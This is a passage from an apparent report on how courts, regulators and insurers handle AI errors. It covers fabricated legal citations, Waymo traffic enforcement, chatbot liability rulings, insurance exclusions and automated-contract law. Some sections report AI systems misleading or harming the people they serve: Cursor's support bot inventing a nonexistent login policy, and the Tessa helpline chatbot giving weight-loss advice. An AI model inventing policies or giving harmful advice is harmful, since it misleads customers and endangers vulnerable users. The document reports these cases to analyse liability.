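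Some lawyers have kept citing fabricated cases after a warning. One promised the Alabama Supreme Court that it would not happen again and then cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence", according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. A federal judge in Indiana had concluded in February 2025 that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct".

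The rise in cases does not prove this, because cases could have risen even if each user had become more careful. Many more people were using AI. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96 percent of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work in 2026, up from 80 percent a year earlier. According to the newsletter Lawyer Ex Machina, a March 2026 working paper by Anand Shah and Joshua Levy found that people without lawyers had brought more federal cases since generative AI arrived, and had filed more documents in each. Judges and opponents have also learned to look for fake citations.

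Known incidents are also rare compared with all litigation. Clio estimated one for every 41,000 American cases filed since the start of 2023, but acknowledged that this counts only the errors someone caught. The share of AI-assisted filings that contain fabricated citations would be a more useful figure, but nobody knows it.

New cases declined during 2026. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by November 23. Late additions may raise the most recent figures, but the count was already falling by the second quarter. The total for 2026 had still reached 1,390 by November 23, compared with 944 for all earlier years combined.

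Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the recent decline. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT that had been available for free, and found no steady improvement. About 25 percent of the citations from early versions were false. The rate fell to 1.23 percent in mid-2024 but had risen to 6.57 percent with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Their experiment did not include the models released in 2026, so Charlotin could still be right.

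Penalties also became more severe over the same period, which may have helped. If they were the main cause, cases involving lawyers should have fallen faster than those involving self-represented people, who seldom have to pay. The quarterly figures Robert reports do not separate the two groups. Part of the decline could also come from a change in the kind of error, since a false description of a real case is harder to notice than a case that does not exist.

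The evidence suggests that small penalties are a weak deterrent on their own. They cannot deter people who do not know that a chatbot invents cases. After *Mata*, few lawyers could credibly plead ignorance, but a busy lawyer may still skip checking citations if getting caught seems unlikely and the usual fine is about $3,000. Courts could catch more fabricated citations by screening documents as people file them. In tests by Liu and colleagues, all but the weakest AI model found more than 80 percent of the nonexistent cases when they could search legal databases. But fewer than half of the passages that GPT-5 flagged in these tests contained a planted error, so a clerk would have to check each warning before a judge acted on it.

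## Traffic tickets for cars without drivers

Fines of a few thousand dollars have not stopped lawyers from citing invented cases. Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis, has received thousands of much smaller fines in San Francisco, and its cars still park illegally. Traffic enforcement is the only area where officials have applied a cheap, routine procedure to large numbers of machines that act by themselves. Officials could use it on parked cars from the start, but not on cars that broke the law while moving.

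### Parking tickets

An officer issues a parking ticket against a car's licence plate, and the registered owner has to pay even if someone else parked the car. Nobody needs to identify a driver, so San Francisco could fine Waymo without changing any rules. The figures below come from Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) and, for the fleet in 2024, from heise online's *Waymo*.

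| Period | Parking tickets in San Francisco | Waymo's fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 589 | About 300 cars in the city |
| 2025 | 4,178 | More than 800 in the Bay Area by August |
| January to mid-July 2026 | 4,131 | More than 1,200 in the Bay Area |

Waymo's fines came to $65,065 in 2024. From January 2025 to mid-July 2026, they came to $957,008, or about $115 a ticket. Waymo still receives only a small share of the city's parking tickets. San Francisco issued 1.2 million in 2024, about 2,000 for each one Waymo received.

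At the pace of early 2026, Waymo would receive about 13 times as many tickets in a year as in 2024, with roughly four times as many cars. Some of the increase may come from each car making more trips, but the fines have clearly not solved the problem. They cost the company about $1,700 a day, or roughly $2 per car.

Maxwell (2026) reports in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* that the most common offence was stopping in spaces reserved for particular vehicles, such as tour buses, and that a single address near Pier 39 accounted for 577 tickets. A human driver who learns to avoid that address has no effect on other drivers, but Waymo could presumably keep its whole fleet away with one software change. The number of tickets there therefore suggests that the fines gave the company little reason to fix the problem quickly. Waymo told Gazetteer SF that it pays its tickets through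 a city programme for fleets and is working to improve its cars' parking.

### A citation form with no box for a robot

Early on September 27, 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, were checking for drunk drivers when a Waymo made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They pulled it over and found no driver to ticket. The department wrote on social media that its citation books "don't have a box for 'robot'" (Newsday, 2025).

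In Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn*, a San Bruno sergeant explained that state law allowed officers to cite only human drivers for moving violations. The article defended this rule in general because the person who broke the law gets the ticket, even if someone else owns the car. That is a good reason to spare an owner who has lent the car to a friend, but it doesn't apply to a driverless taxi, because the company that runs the car also controls how it drives.

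Under a 2018 executive order, Arizona police could cite the person or company testing or operating a fully autonomous vehicle. But officers also need a practical way to do so. In June 2024, Phoenix police stopped a Waymo that had driven into an oncoming lane. According to their dispatch records, they were unable to issue a citation to a computer.

### Assembly Bill 1777

Assembly member Phil Ting introduced *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (California Legislature, 2024) in January 2024, and it became law that September, exactly a year before the San Bruno officers stopped the Waymo after its U-turn. Complaints about driverless cars had begun by January 2023, when San Francisco's transportation authority asked state regulators to refuse Waymo permission to operate commercially throughout the city. Its letter mentioned emergency calls about cars that blocked traffic or drove erratically, according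 to a California State Assembly analysis.

The new procedure could not start until the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses drivers and issues permits for driverless cars, had written detailed rules. The DMV approved them on April 28, 2026, according to Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. For taxis already carrying passengers, the rules are in the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. Since July 1, 2026, the procedure has worked as follows:

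1. An officer who sees an apparent traffic violation may issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". It must state the suspected violation, the date, time and place, and the licence plate, and confirm that the car was driving itself.
2. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers, or gives it to a company representative who comes to the scene. An officer who did not stop the car has 72 hours to send copies to the company and the DMV.
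3. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. If the officer has requested a priority review because the driving seemed dangerous, the company has only 24 hours.
4. The DMV reviews the incident and can demand more information, such as video, sensor data, the software version and a list of similar incidents.
5. The DMV decides whether the company has to correct anything.

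The notice goes to the "manufacturer", which here means the company behind the autonomous technology. Jaguar built the car that made the U-turn in San Bruno, but a notice would go to Waymo. A DMV spokesman quoted in the Miami Herald called the manufacturer "the entity responsible for correcting the behavior".

Neither the rule on these notices, often called tickets, nor the statute behind it sets a fine. Under Public.Law's text of *Vehicle Code section 38752*, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company may contest it. The main threat is to the company's permit. The California DMV warned manufacturers in its *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) that it may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit if the company forwards a notice late. It may also do so if it finds that the cars pose an unreasonable risk.

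A human driver who runs a red light usually has to pay a fine, and one who keeps doing it may lose their licence. California's new procedure has an equivalent of losing the licence but not of the fine. Leaving out the fine is defensible, since the parking tickets suggest that Waymo would hardly notice an ordinary traffic fine. But without one, a notice has no effect on the company unless the DMV decides to act on it.

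The procedure is also weak because it relies on the company to report its own suspected violation. The rules do not require the officer to send the DMV a copy of the notice after a traffic stop. The threat to its permit gives the company a strong reason to comply, but only if the DMV could learn of an unreported notice some other way.

Police have been able to issue the notices for five months, but no count is publicly known. Outsiders also cannot tell which violations officers report or what the DMV does about them. Parking violations are easier to track, because a local news site was able to obtain the city's ticket data.

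### The freeway ban

In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway rides in several cities to improve how its cars responded to construction zones. On November 5, after the rides had resumed, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

The next day, highway patrol officers on Interstate 280 were holding traffic behind their cars while they cleared debris from the road. A Waymo tried to get past, and several officers had to move their patrol cars to block it, according to Potter in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*.

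Nobody was hurt in either incident, but on November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reported that the restriction covers both of the company's driverless permits, one for testing and one for carrying the public. The DMV called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones.

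That finding matters because the DMV normally must give 30 days' notice before restricting a permit for safety reasons, but can act immediately against an imminent hazard. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force meanwhile. To return to the freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

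Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which the Californian order did not cover (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was voluntary compliance, but only by the company that had received the order. Waymo would also have found it very hard to defend an injury in Arizona a week after California's warning.

There is no public evidence that earlier notices contributed to the ban. The DMV said that the cars had entered the closure on Route 101 "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions implemented following similar incidents", and it did not mention notices in its published reasons. Potter found no report of a citation for the incident on Interstate 280, and the highway patrol said it had not been in contact with Waymo about it. Notices might have contributed in ways that were not made public, since the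 DMV can demand information from a company after receiving one. On the available evidence, though, the DMV acted on a few dangerous incidents rather than on many small violations.

Texas officials documented at least 19 instances in one school year of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, sometimes while students were getting on or off. In December 2025, the company announced a voluntary recall of the software, according to Fortune (2025). Nineteen similar incidents would have been hard to dismiss as bad luck. A reliable count of California's notices could also make repeated violations there hard to dismiss, even without fines.

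### Waymo's crash record

According to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 percent. These figures imply about 185 such crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

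This was the company's own comparison, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, had also found a large difference in July. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reported the institute's figures as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's advantage was 35 percent in San Francisco, compared with over 70 percent in Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

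Waymo's safety claim and the DMV's finding could both be right, though the headline of *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) contrasts the claim with the ban. An average over hundreds of millions of miles can hide a repeated failure in a rare situation, and a car that drives into a closed lane could hit several workers at once. The DMV had to judge how the cars behaved around freeway construction, and the overall crash rate is weak evidence of that.

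The ban could also lead to more crashes, because some passengers will make the same freeway trips with human drivers, who crash more often on average. Whether this added risk outweighs the danger to construction workers depends on crash rates for freeways alone, which the overall comparisons do not provide.

### Whom the procedure reaches

The traffic laws needed no change, but the procedure for ticketing moving violations did, because it required a person at the controls. The U-turn in San Bruno was illegal even without a driver, and the officers recognised it immediately. Parking enforcement did not require a driver, so it worked for driverless cars as soon as they arrived. Assembly Bill 1777 largely fixed the procedure for moving violations by letting officers address the notice to a company.

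Parking tickets for Waymo's cars reach the right company but have little effect on its conduct. Waymo both owns the cars and controls their software. If people buy their own driverless cars, the owner will not control the software. The owner would still receive the parking tickets, even though only the manufacturer could change how the car chooses a space, whereas a notice for an illegal U-turn would go to the manufacturer. Holding the owner responsible is easy, but it may penalise someone who cannot correct the problem.

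Both procedures also depend on a licence plate that any officer can read, and the freeway ban depended on a permit that the DMV could restrict. Software agents that buy or delete things usually have neither.

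## What the cases share, where they differ and how far they have spread

San Francisco fines Waymo for a badly parked car without asking whether the company was careless, whereas Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada was. The disputes also differ in who had to answer, how much a warning helped and how long a result took:

| Dispute | Who had to answer | Fault required | Effect of warnings | Result | Time taken |
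|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot | Deployer | Yes | Airline relied on none | C$812.02 | 15 months from the false answer |
| German clinic's chatbot | Deployer | No | Clinic relied on none | Injunction and €260 | 13 months from the warning letter |
| Google's search summaries (Munich) | Google, as developer and deployer | No | Too well hidden to help Google | Interim injunction | Under 4 months from the first letter |
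| Chinese chatbot (Hangzhou) | Nobody | Yes | Helped the company | Claim dismissed | About 5 months from the lawsuit |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Nobody | Yes | Helped the company | Claim dismissed | 2 years from the false answer |
| US consent orders | Company selling the AI product | No | Not at issue | Limits on claims or products, sometimes a payment | Varies |
| DeepSeek's warnings | Developer | Left open | Subject of the case | Clearer warnings | 8½ months from the opening of the case |
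| Revolut's chatbot | Deployer | Not disputed | Firm relied on none | £100 in one case, a £23.97 upgrade in another | About 5 months at most |
| Fabricated citations | Person who filed them | Usually a failure to check | No excuse | From a reminder to a suspension | Decided during the main case |
| Waymo's parking | Registered owner | No | Not relevant | About $115 a ticket | On the spot |

None of these decision-makers held an AI system itself responsible. Every order, payment and fine fell on a person or company that had sold or used the system. The Hangzhou court ruled for the company, but it also denied that a chatbot could be a legal actor. The decision-makers disagreed about what a claimant must prove once the output counts as the company's own.

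### Why similar errors led to different results

The remedy sought explains more of the split in outcomes than anything else. After Baidu's AI attributed a criminal record to a Nanjing lawyer, he asked for an apology and money. The judges ordered the apology but refused the money, although both claims rested on the same facts and were against the same defendant. Both German injunctions fit this pattern, because neither court had to find fault. They are weaker evidence, since German law might have favoured the claimants for other reasons. Asking only for an order does not guarantee success, since the perfume distributor in Berlin did so and lost four days after the Munich judgment.

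The subject of a false answer matters most when a claimant has to prove carelessness. Air Canada, the clinic and Revolut gave false answers about their own fares, doctors and account rules, and could have checked those answers against their own records. Liang asked about a university and Riehl about a lawsuit, and the companies behind the chatbots they used had no special knowledge of either.

Google lost over statements about other people's businesses, which seems to break this pattern, but the Munich judges thought it could have compared its summaries with the pages they were based on. A better test may therefore be whether the company had a reliable source available. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a paper on insuring AI losses, analyses the Air Canada error in a similar way, noting that a correct policy existed but nothing tied the chatbot's answers to it. The Hangzhou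 ruling is harder to defend on that view, because the company's software could look up documents and the university's website had the right answer.

Being a customer can help or hurt a claimant. Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was a customer, and no ruling in these cases made an AI company pay damages to a non-customer for a false statement. But customers also accept terms and see warnings, which counted against Liang. Walters had done neither and still lost, partly because the only person known to have read the accusation did not believe it.

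The results also track how visible the warnings were. Google kept its explanations behind a three-dot symbol and lost, while the Hangzhou company had notices in three places and won. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the document. Yet in both cases where a warning helped, the answer concerned someone other than the company and the claimant wanted money, so the warning may not have decided the outcome.

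A more informative case would be one in which a customer loses money by believing a chatbot's answer about the company's prices, despite a clear warning beside the answer. The warning would weaken the claim that the customer's trust was reasonable, but the customer could reply that the company was best placed to know its own prices.

### Later decisions that cite the earlier ones

Among the chatbot and search cases, the Munich judgment against Google has had the clearest influence on other courts. Within four months, a court in Aachen relied on it in a case involving a different claimant and a different Google product. *Mata*, the New York ruling on invented citations, has had even more influence, since higher-ranking appeals courts have quoted it.

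The Air Canada ruling is more famous than either, but its influence on other decisions is harder to establish. General web searches find no later decision that relies on it, but they do not cover CanLII, which lists later citations of each case, so Canadian tribunals may have cited it. The Hamm court reached a similar result without relying on it.

In October 2026, Durman and colleagues knew of no reported South African case that had applied the law on misleading statements to an AI chatbot. They thought South African courts might well adopt the tribunal's reasoning, but noted that South African law already recognises negligent misrepresentation and that a 2008 consumer statute prohibits misleading statements. A South African judge could therefore hold a company responsible for what its chatbot says without citing the Air Canada decision.

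In British Columbia, a dispute about the tribunal's powers may have left its members with fewer airline cases in which to apply Rivers's ruling. In 2025, a judge of the province's Supreme Court found that the tribunal could not decide compensation claims over flights. The Court of Appeal disagreed on August 26, 2026, according to a notice from the Civil Resolution Tribunal. Tribunal members must follow the Court of Appeal's decision, though they don't have to follow Rivers's.

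### What companies did without an order

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by Anysphere, were logged out when they switched devices. Some wrote to customer support and received an email from "Sam" saying that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Fortune reported that Sam was an AI system and that no such policy existed. A security update had caused the logouts.

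The story spread on developer forums, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* records that some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a company co-founder, wrote on Reddit that the email was "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". According to eWeek, the company then began labelling AI-written support replies.

Truell's response is consistent with the Air Canada ruling because he did not suggest that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. But admitting the mistake had little downside for the company, because the invented policy was stricter than the real one and no customer wanted to enforce it. If Sam had invented a generous refund, the company would have had to choose between paying it and disowning the answer. Truell also had a good reason to act quickly regardless of the Canadian ruling, because users were leaving.

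The labels may help customers judge how far to trust a reply. They could also help Anysphere in a later dispute, because a customer who knew that AI wrote the reply would find it harder to prove that relying on it was reasonable.

Publicity had this effect eight months before the Air Canada ruling. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, replaced its human helpline with a chatbot called Tessa. Activists and experts found that Tessa gave harmful advice, including weight-loss tips, and the charity suspended it in June. The case appears in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of how organisations respond when people challenge their AI systems.

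The same study credits the tribunal's ruling for an update Air Canada later made to its system. But in February 2023, a year before the ruling, the airline had written to Moffatt that it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt's screenshot may therefore have led to the update without the ruling.

Companies' terms commonly disclaim the responsibility that the tribunal placed on Air Canada, as Sookman (2024) observed. DeepSeek, Mistral and NOVA AI have since made their warnings more prominent, but only after the Italian competition authority opened cases against them.

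### Insurance exclusions

Insurers have started to address AI in their policies. Verisk, a company whose standard wording many insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to commercial general liability policies, the basic cover that businesses buy against claims by outsiders. Jones Day (2026), an American law firm, expected widespread adoption because the industry relies heavily on Verisk's forms.

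The new exclusions would probably not have affected a claim like Moffatt's. General liability insurance covers injuries, damage to property and certain other wrongs such as defamation, but usually not a customer's purely financial loss. A solar company's lawsuit over a false search summary is closer to what such a policy covers. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* suggests that a company in Air Canada's position would look to professional liability or errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in a company's services. Whether that insurance would pay depends on the policy's wording.

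An exclusion from the insurer Berkley is more directly relevant to such claims. Carrier Management (2026) reported that Berkley introduced the exclusion, which it calls "absolute", in 2025 for several kinds of policy, including errors and omissions insurance.

Whether an exclusion applies will also depend on how it defines generative AI. Verisk defines it as a "machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. If Air Canada's chatbot only repeated answers that people had written in advance, it did not meet this definition, and an insurer could not have used the exclusion to refuse a claim over the best-known chatbot error.

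Other insurers have filed broader wording. In Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, a presenter warned that some of it could amount to "a total exclusion for any loss where AI played a role". Such a clause might exclude almost any business loss, since staff use AI to write emails and look up prices.

It is not yet clear how many businesses have these exclusions in their policies. The law firm Fenwick found that insurers that expressly addressed AI were more likely to exclude it than to cover it. In July 2026, Carrier Management reported that insurers were still undecided. Some might charge an additional premium for AI risks instead of excluding them, and business customers could object when they renew their policies.

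Exclusions are good evidence that insurers expect businesses to be liable for what their AI systems produce, but they do little to show that small rulings created that expectation, because an insurer worried about copyright lawsuits or injuries would want the same wording. The exclusions could still affect companies' conduct more than the rulings do. A company that knows it is uninsured for its chatbot's mistakes has a strong reason to test the chatbot, but *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* warns that many companies may not know they lack cover.

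### Japan's guide and a scratched car

In April 2026 Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (2026) published *AI利活用における民事責任の解釈適用に関する手引き*, a guide to civil liability for the use of AI. It was responding to complaints that companies hesitated to develop or adopt AI because nobody knew who would be liable for its mistakes. Japan had few court rulings on the question, and more would take years. The guide explains how existing law would probably apply, mainly when AI harms someone outside the contract between the companies involved. It creates no new rules and leaves final decisions to the courts.

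The guide divides AI systems into two types according to how people use them. If a person is supposed to make the final decision, as when a lawyer uses AI for research, the business using the system must take the same care as it would without AI. The developer will rarely be liable as long as it has explained the system's limits clearly. But if users cannot easily foresee or control the risk, the developer may also have to build in safeguards.

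To support this view, the guide cites a small dispute from before ChatGPT. A driver followed a car navigation system into a narrow road, where overhanging trees scratched the car, and then sued the manufacturers. The Fukushima District Court dismissed the claim in 2018. It reasoned that the system could not reflect the state of every road, that the driver could best see the danger, and that the screen and manual warned drivers to follow actual road conditions. The driver's own decision therefore broke the causal link between the route and the scratches.

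Other systems replace human judgment, so there is no final human decision for a court to examine. For these systems, the guide draws on two Supreme Court rulings on cash machines. In 1993 the court held that a bank was normally not liable when a thief used a genuine card and the correct PIN. In 2003 it added that, to avoid liability, the bank must have done what it could to prevent unauthorised withdrawals when setting up and running the whole system. The guide suggests judging a business that relies on AI in the same way, by how it built and supervised the process. A company could use this approach only for a system reliable enough to be trusted with the decision, and the ministry expects parties to argue about whether a particular system meets that standard.

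A customer service chatbot would probably belong to the second type, because no employee reads its answers before customers do. A Japanese court that followed the guide would examine how the company had tested and monitored the chatbot. Rivers could not do this because Air Canada gave him no evidence. A careful company might escape liability for a false answer, as the Chinese company did.

The guide's introduction surveys foreign developments, including European legislation, a Californian statute and American lawsuits over biased hiring and self-driving cars, but does not mention the Air Canada ruling. The guide is still good evidence that a small dispute can shape official advice, because a case about scratched paintwork now supports a general rule for a large class of AI systems. But that case was more than seven years old and about navigation, and the rule favours developers.

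### New York and California

Three months after the Air Canada ruling, New York state senator Gonzalez introduced a bill on liability for false information from chatbots (New York State Senate, *Senate Bill S9381*, 2024). It would have applied to businesses, institutions and government bodies with more than 20 employees that use a chatbot in place of a human representative. It expressly excluded outside developers that license chatbots to them.

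Such an organisation "may not disclaim liability of any kind" if its chatbot gives materially misleading, incorrect, contradictory or harmful information and a user suffers a financial loss or other demonstrable harm. It would escape liability if it corrected the information and substantially or completely remedied the harm within 30 days of notice. It would also have to ensure that the chatbot's answers matched its formal policies and terms of service.

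Moffatt's dispute shows how the 30-day period would work. Moffatt sent Air Canada the screenshot on February 5, 2023, so under a law like this one, the airline could have ended its liability by fixing the chatbot and refunding most or all of the fare difference by early March. The C$200 coupon it offered would hardly have been enough, since Rivers put the loss at C$650.88. The bill would reward companies that settle quickly, but customers who do not complain would gain nothing from the deadline.

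The bill goes further than the tribunal did, because Rivers had no disclaimer to consider. It is also harder on companies than the Hangzhou court, which counted notices in the company's favour. The official summary describes the bill as imposing liability, but the bill's main sentence only stops organisations from disclaiming liability. A court might therefore still require proof of carelessness, although the duty to ensure that answers match official policies suggests otherwise.

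The text does not name Air Canada, and the timing alone does not prove that the ruling prompted it. The content is slightly better evidence, because the text singles out chatbots that contradict their owner's formal policies. Moffatt encountered exactly that problem, and a legislator worried about hallucinations in general would have had less reason to focus on it.

The 2024 bill never left committee. Assembly member Vanel reintroduced it in January 2025, and a Senate version followed in February. Open States' *S 5668* (2025) records that the Senate version was ready for a final vote by March 17 but lists no vote, and the bill went to the Rules Committee on June 13. The amended Assembly version, in the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A222A* (2025), adds a definition of "companion chatbots", which simulate a personal relationship with the user, so the proposal had grown beyond disputes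 about company policies. The Assembly version was still in committee in January 2026, and any version that has not become law by the end of the year will have to be reintroduced in the next legislature.

California has gone further by enacting Assembly Bill 316, which bars the defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The law would rule out both the "separate legal entity" defence as Rivers understood it and the German clinic's argument that its chatbot had produced the answers without any human decision.

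Assembly Bill 316 still allows defendants to dispute causation and foreseeability. Under it, OpenAI could have used all the arguments that defeated Walters, and the Hangzhou company could have pointed out that nobody can predict every answer a general chatbot will give. The bill settles the question on which the small rulings mostly agreed, but not the ones that divided them.

The statute resembles those rulings, but that does not show that they influenced it. The German rulings could not have influenced one major European reform, the revised Product Liability Directive, because it took effect in December 2024, before any of them were issued.

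### Old law, settlements and headlines

The most serious objection to treating these disputes as a source of new standards is that the tribunals only applied old law. Sookman argued this about the Air Canada ruling, and the citation record supports him. The Canadian and German decisions reached similar results on attribution from separate national sources, as one would expect if existing law already settled the question.

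But the reasoning in the old cases does not fit generative AI very well. In the 1972 case about the insurer State Farm, the American judges held the company responsible because a computer follows the information and directions of its programmers. "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," they wrote. That is true of a program that renews insurance policies according to fixed rules, but nobody at the German clinic had directed its chatbot to award specialist titles. The Hamm court reached the same result as the old cases by emphasising instead that the clinic had put the chatbot into operation and had enough influence over it.

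A second objection is that published rulings may give a misleading picture, because the strongest claims against companies end in settlements. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the American legal scholar Marc Galanter distinguished "repeat players", who expect many similar disputes, from "one-shotters", who have only one. A repeat player can settle a claim that might produce an unfavourable rule and fight one that might produce a favourable rule. A one-shotter usually cares only about the outcome of their own claim.

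Some of the American disputes fit this account. OpenAI fought Walters and won a useful ruling, while Meta settled with Robby Starbuck. Air Canada does not fit, since it let a C$880 claim go to a decision and sent an employee with an undeveloped argument. Sookman, quoted in the National Magazine, asked whether the airline would have done better to settle, and said nobody knew whether it had tried. The only offer mentioned in the decision is the coupon. The airline probably did not expect a small claims case to produce a rule anyone would notice.

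Other companies now have good reason to settle similar claims rather than risk a ruling like the one against Air Canada. If they do, tribunals will have fewer chances to cite that ruling. Few later citations could then be a sign of its influence, but outsiders cannot tell because settlements are usually private. Repetition in later decisions is therefore a less reliable test of the ruling's influence than it first appears.

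Consumer associations change the balance because they are repeat players too. Galanter suggested that people with single claims could gain some of these advantages by organising. Verbraucherzentrale NRW had sued the clinic before, and it would not drop the chatbot dispute without a signed undertaking. That helps explain why a disagreement over €260 produced a reasoned judgment from a higher regional court, when most customers would have accepted an apology.

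The third objection is that press coverage has overstated the authority of some rulings. In *Courts to Companies* (July 2026), the payments news site PYMNTS reported that "the legal exposure crystallized" with the Air Canada ruling. It also presented the chatbot's answer as a hallucination, although the chatbot was probably not generative.

Managers are more likely to read such articles than the decisions, and a ruling can change their conduct even if it binds no one. But they may learn a different rule from the one the tribunal applied. The full headline said that companies "own" what their chatbots say. Moffatt had to prove more than that, including carelessness and reasonable reliance. A company that had tested its chatbot and displayed a clear warning might have won.

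## Whether the same rules fit AI agents that act

In most of the earlier disputes, a system gave a false answer, and the harm depended on someone believing it. An AI agent can cause harm without anyone believing what it says, because it can order goods, accept terms, delete files or enter a computer. The rule that a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers seems to extend naturally to what its agent does, but it may not settle cases where the customer also uses an agent, or where the agent harms people who had no dealings with its owner.

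### Contracts that no person read

American law dealt with contracts made by software long before language models existed. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model state law, is in force everywhere except New York, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14, in the version on the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* page, allows two programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A retailer therefore cannot get out of a sale just because no employee saw the order.

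The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* calls such a program an "electronic agent", but its drafters regarded the program as a tool. In their comments, they explained that the intention a contract needs comes from programming and using the machine. The drafters also expected that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act autonomously, and they left courts to adapt the definition.

Section 10 protects people who make a mistake while dealing with a company's software. Suppose a shopper wants one $300 coat, types 11 by accident and gets no chance to correct the order. The shopper can cancel the $3,300 purchase by promptly telling the seller, provided they follow reasonable instructions for returning the coats and have not benefited from them. But the right covers "an error made by the individual" (West Virginia Legislature, *Effect of change or error*). If the shopper's own AI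 agent orders the 11 coats, the error is arguably not the individual's, so the shopper may lose this protection and have to rely on the general law of mistake.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has written a newer set of rules for countries to adopt, the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024). Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on who is treated as having taken an automated action. If they have not agreed, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. That person cannot deny that the action is theirs "on the sole ground that the outcome was unexpected".

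Article 8 limits this rule. An automated action still belongs to the system's user, but the other party may not rely on it if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The model law is not binding until a country enacts it. Companies can also write their own rules. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for this purpose, which the European Law Institute has not yet approved.

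### *Quoine v B2C2*

The leading court decision on mistakes in automated contracts involved far more money than a small claim. In April 2017 Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, failed to update some passwords, which cut off its own trading program from outside market prices, and few orders remained on the exchange. B2C2, a trading company, had set its program to use a price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, when there were too few orders to calculate a price. The exchange's software then forced some indebted customers to buy ether at that price, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, normally worth about 12 bitcoin.

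Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 must have known about. A majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal rejected this defence in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal allows Claims against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) explains that the buyers were mistaken about how the platform would work, not about a term of the contract.

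The majority also held that when two programs trade, the programmer's knowledge counts, from the time of writing the program until the contract is made. B2C2 would have lost if its programmer had set the price to exploit other people's mistakes. According to *Algorithmic contracts*, a commentary in the *Singapore Law Review*, it would also have lost if the programmer or user had learned of a possible mistake later and left the program running to profit from it. The judges found that B2C2's programmer had done neither.

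Jonathan Mance, a former British Supreme Court judge sitting in Singapore, dissented. He would have asked whether a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have found it obvious that something had gone fundamentally wrong. He thought such a person would have, because the price was 250 times the market rate.

The majority's test worked because the programs were deterministic, meaning they always did the same thing in the same situation. The programmer had chosen the price of 10 bitcoin, so a court could ask him why. Nobody chooses the individual sentences that an AI shopping agent writes to a retailer. A court could examine the customer's instructions and the provider's design, but it would often find that neither party had thought about the situation. Mance's test avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what anyone knew.

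### A mistaken refund of $300

Suppose a customer bought a $300 coat 45 days ago from a retailer that refunds returns only within 30 days. The customer tells a shopping agent to try to get the money back. The agent writes to the retailer's support bot, which promises a full refund if the customer posts the coat back. The customer does so, paying $20 for postage, but an employee then notices the mistake, refuses the refund and returns the coat. Honouring the promise would have cost the retailer $120, which is the $300 refund minus the $180 it could have got by reselling the coat.

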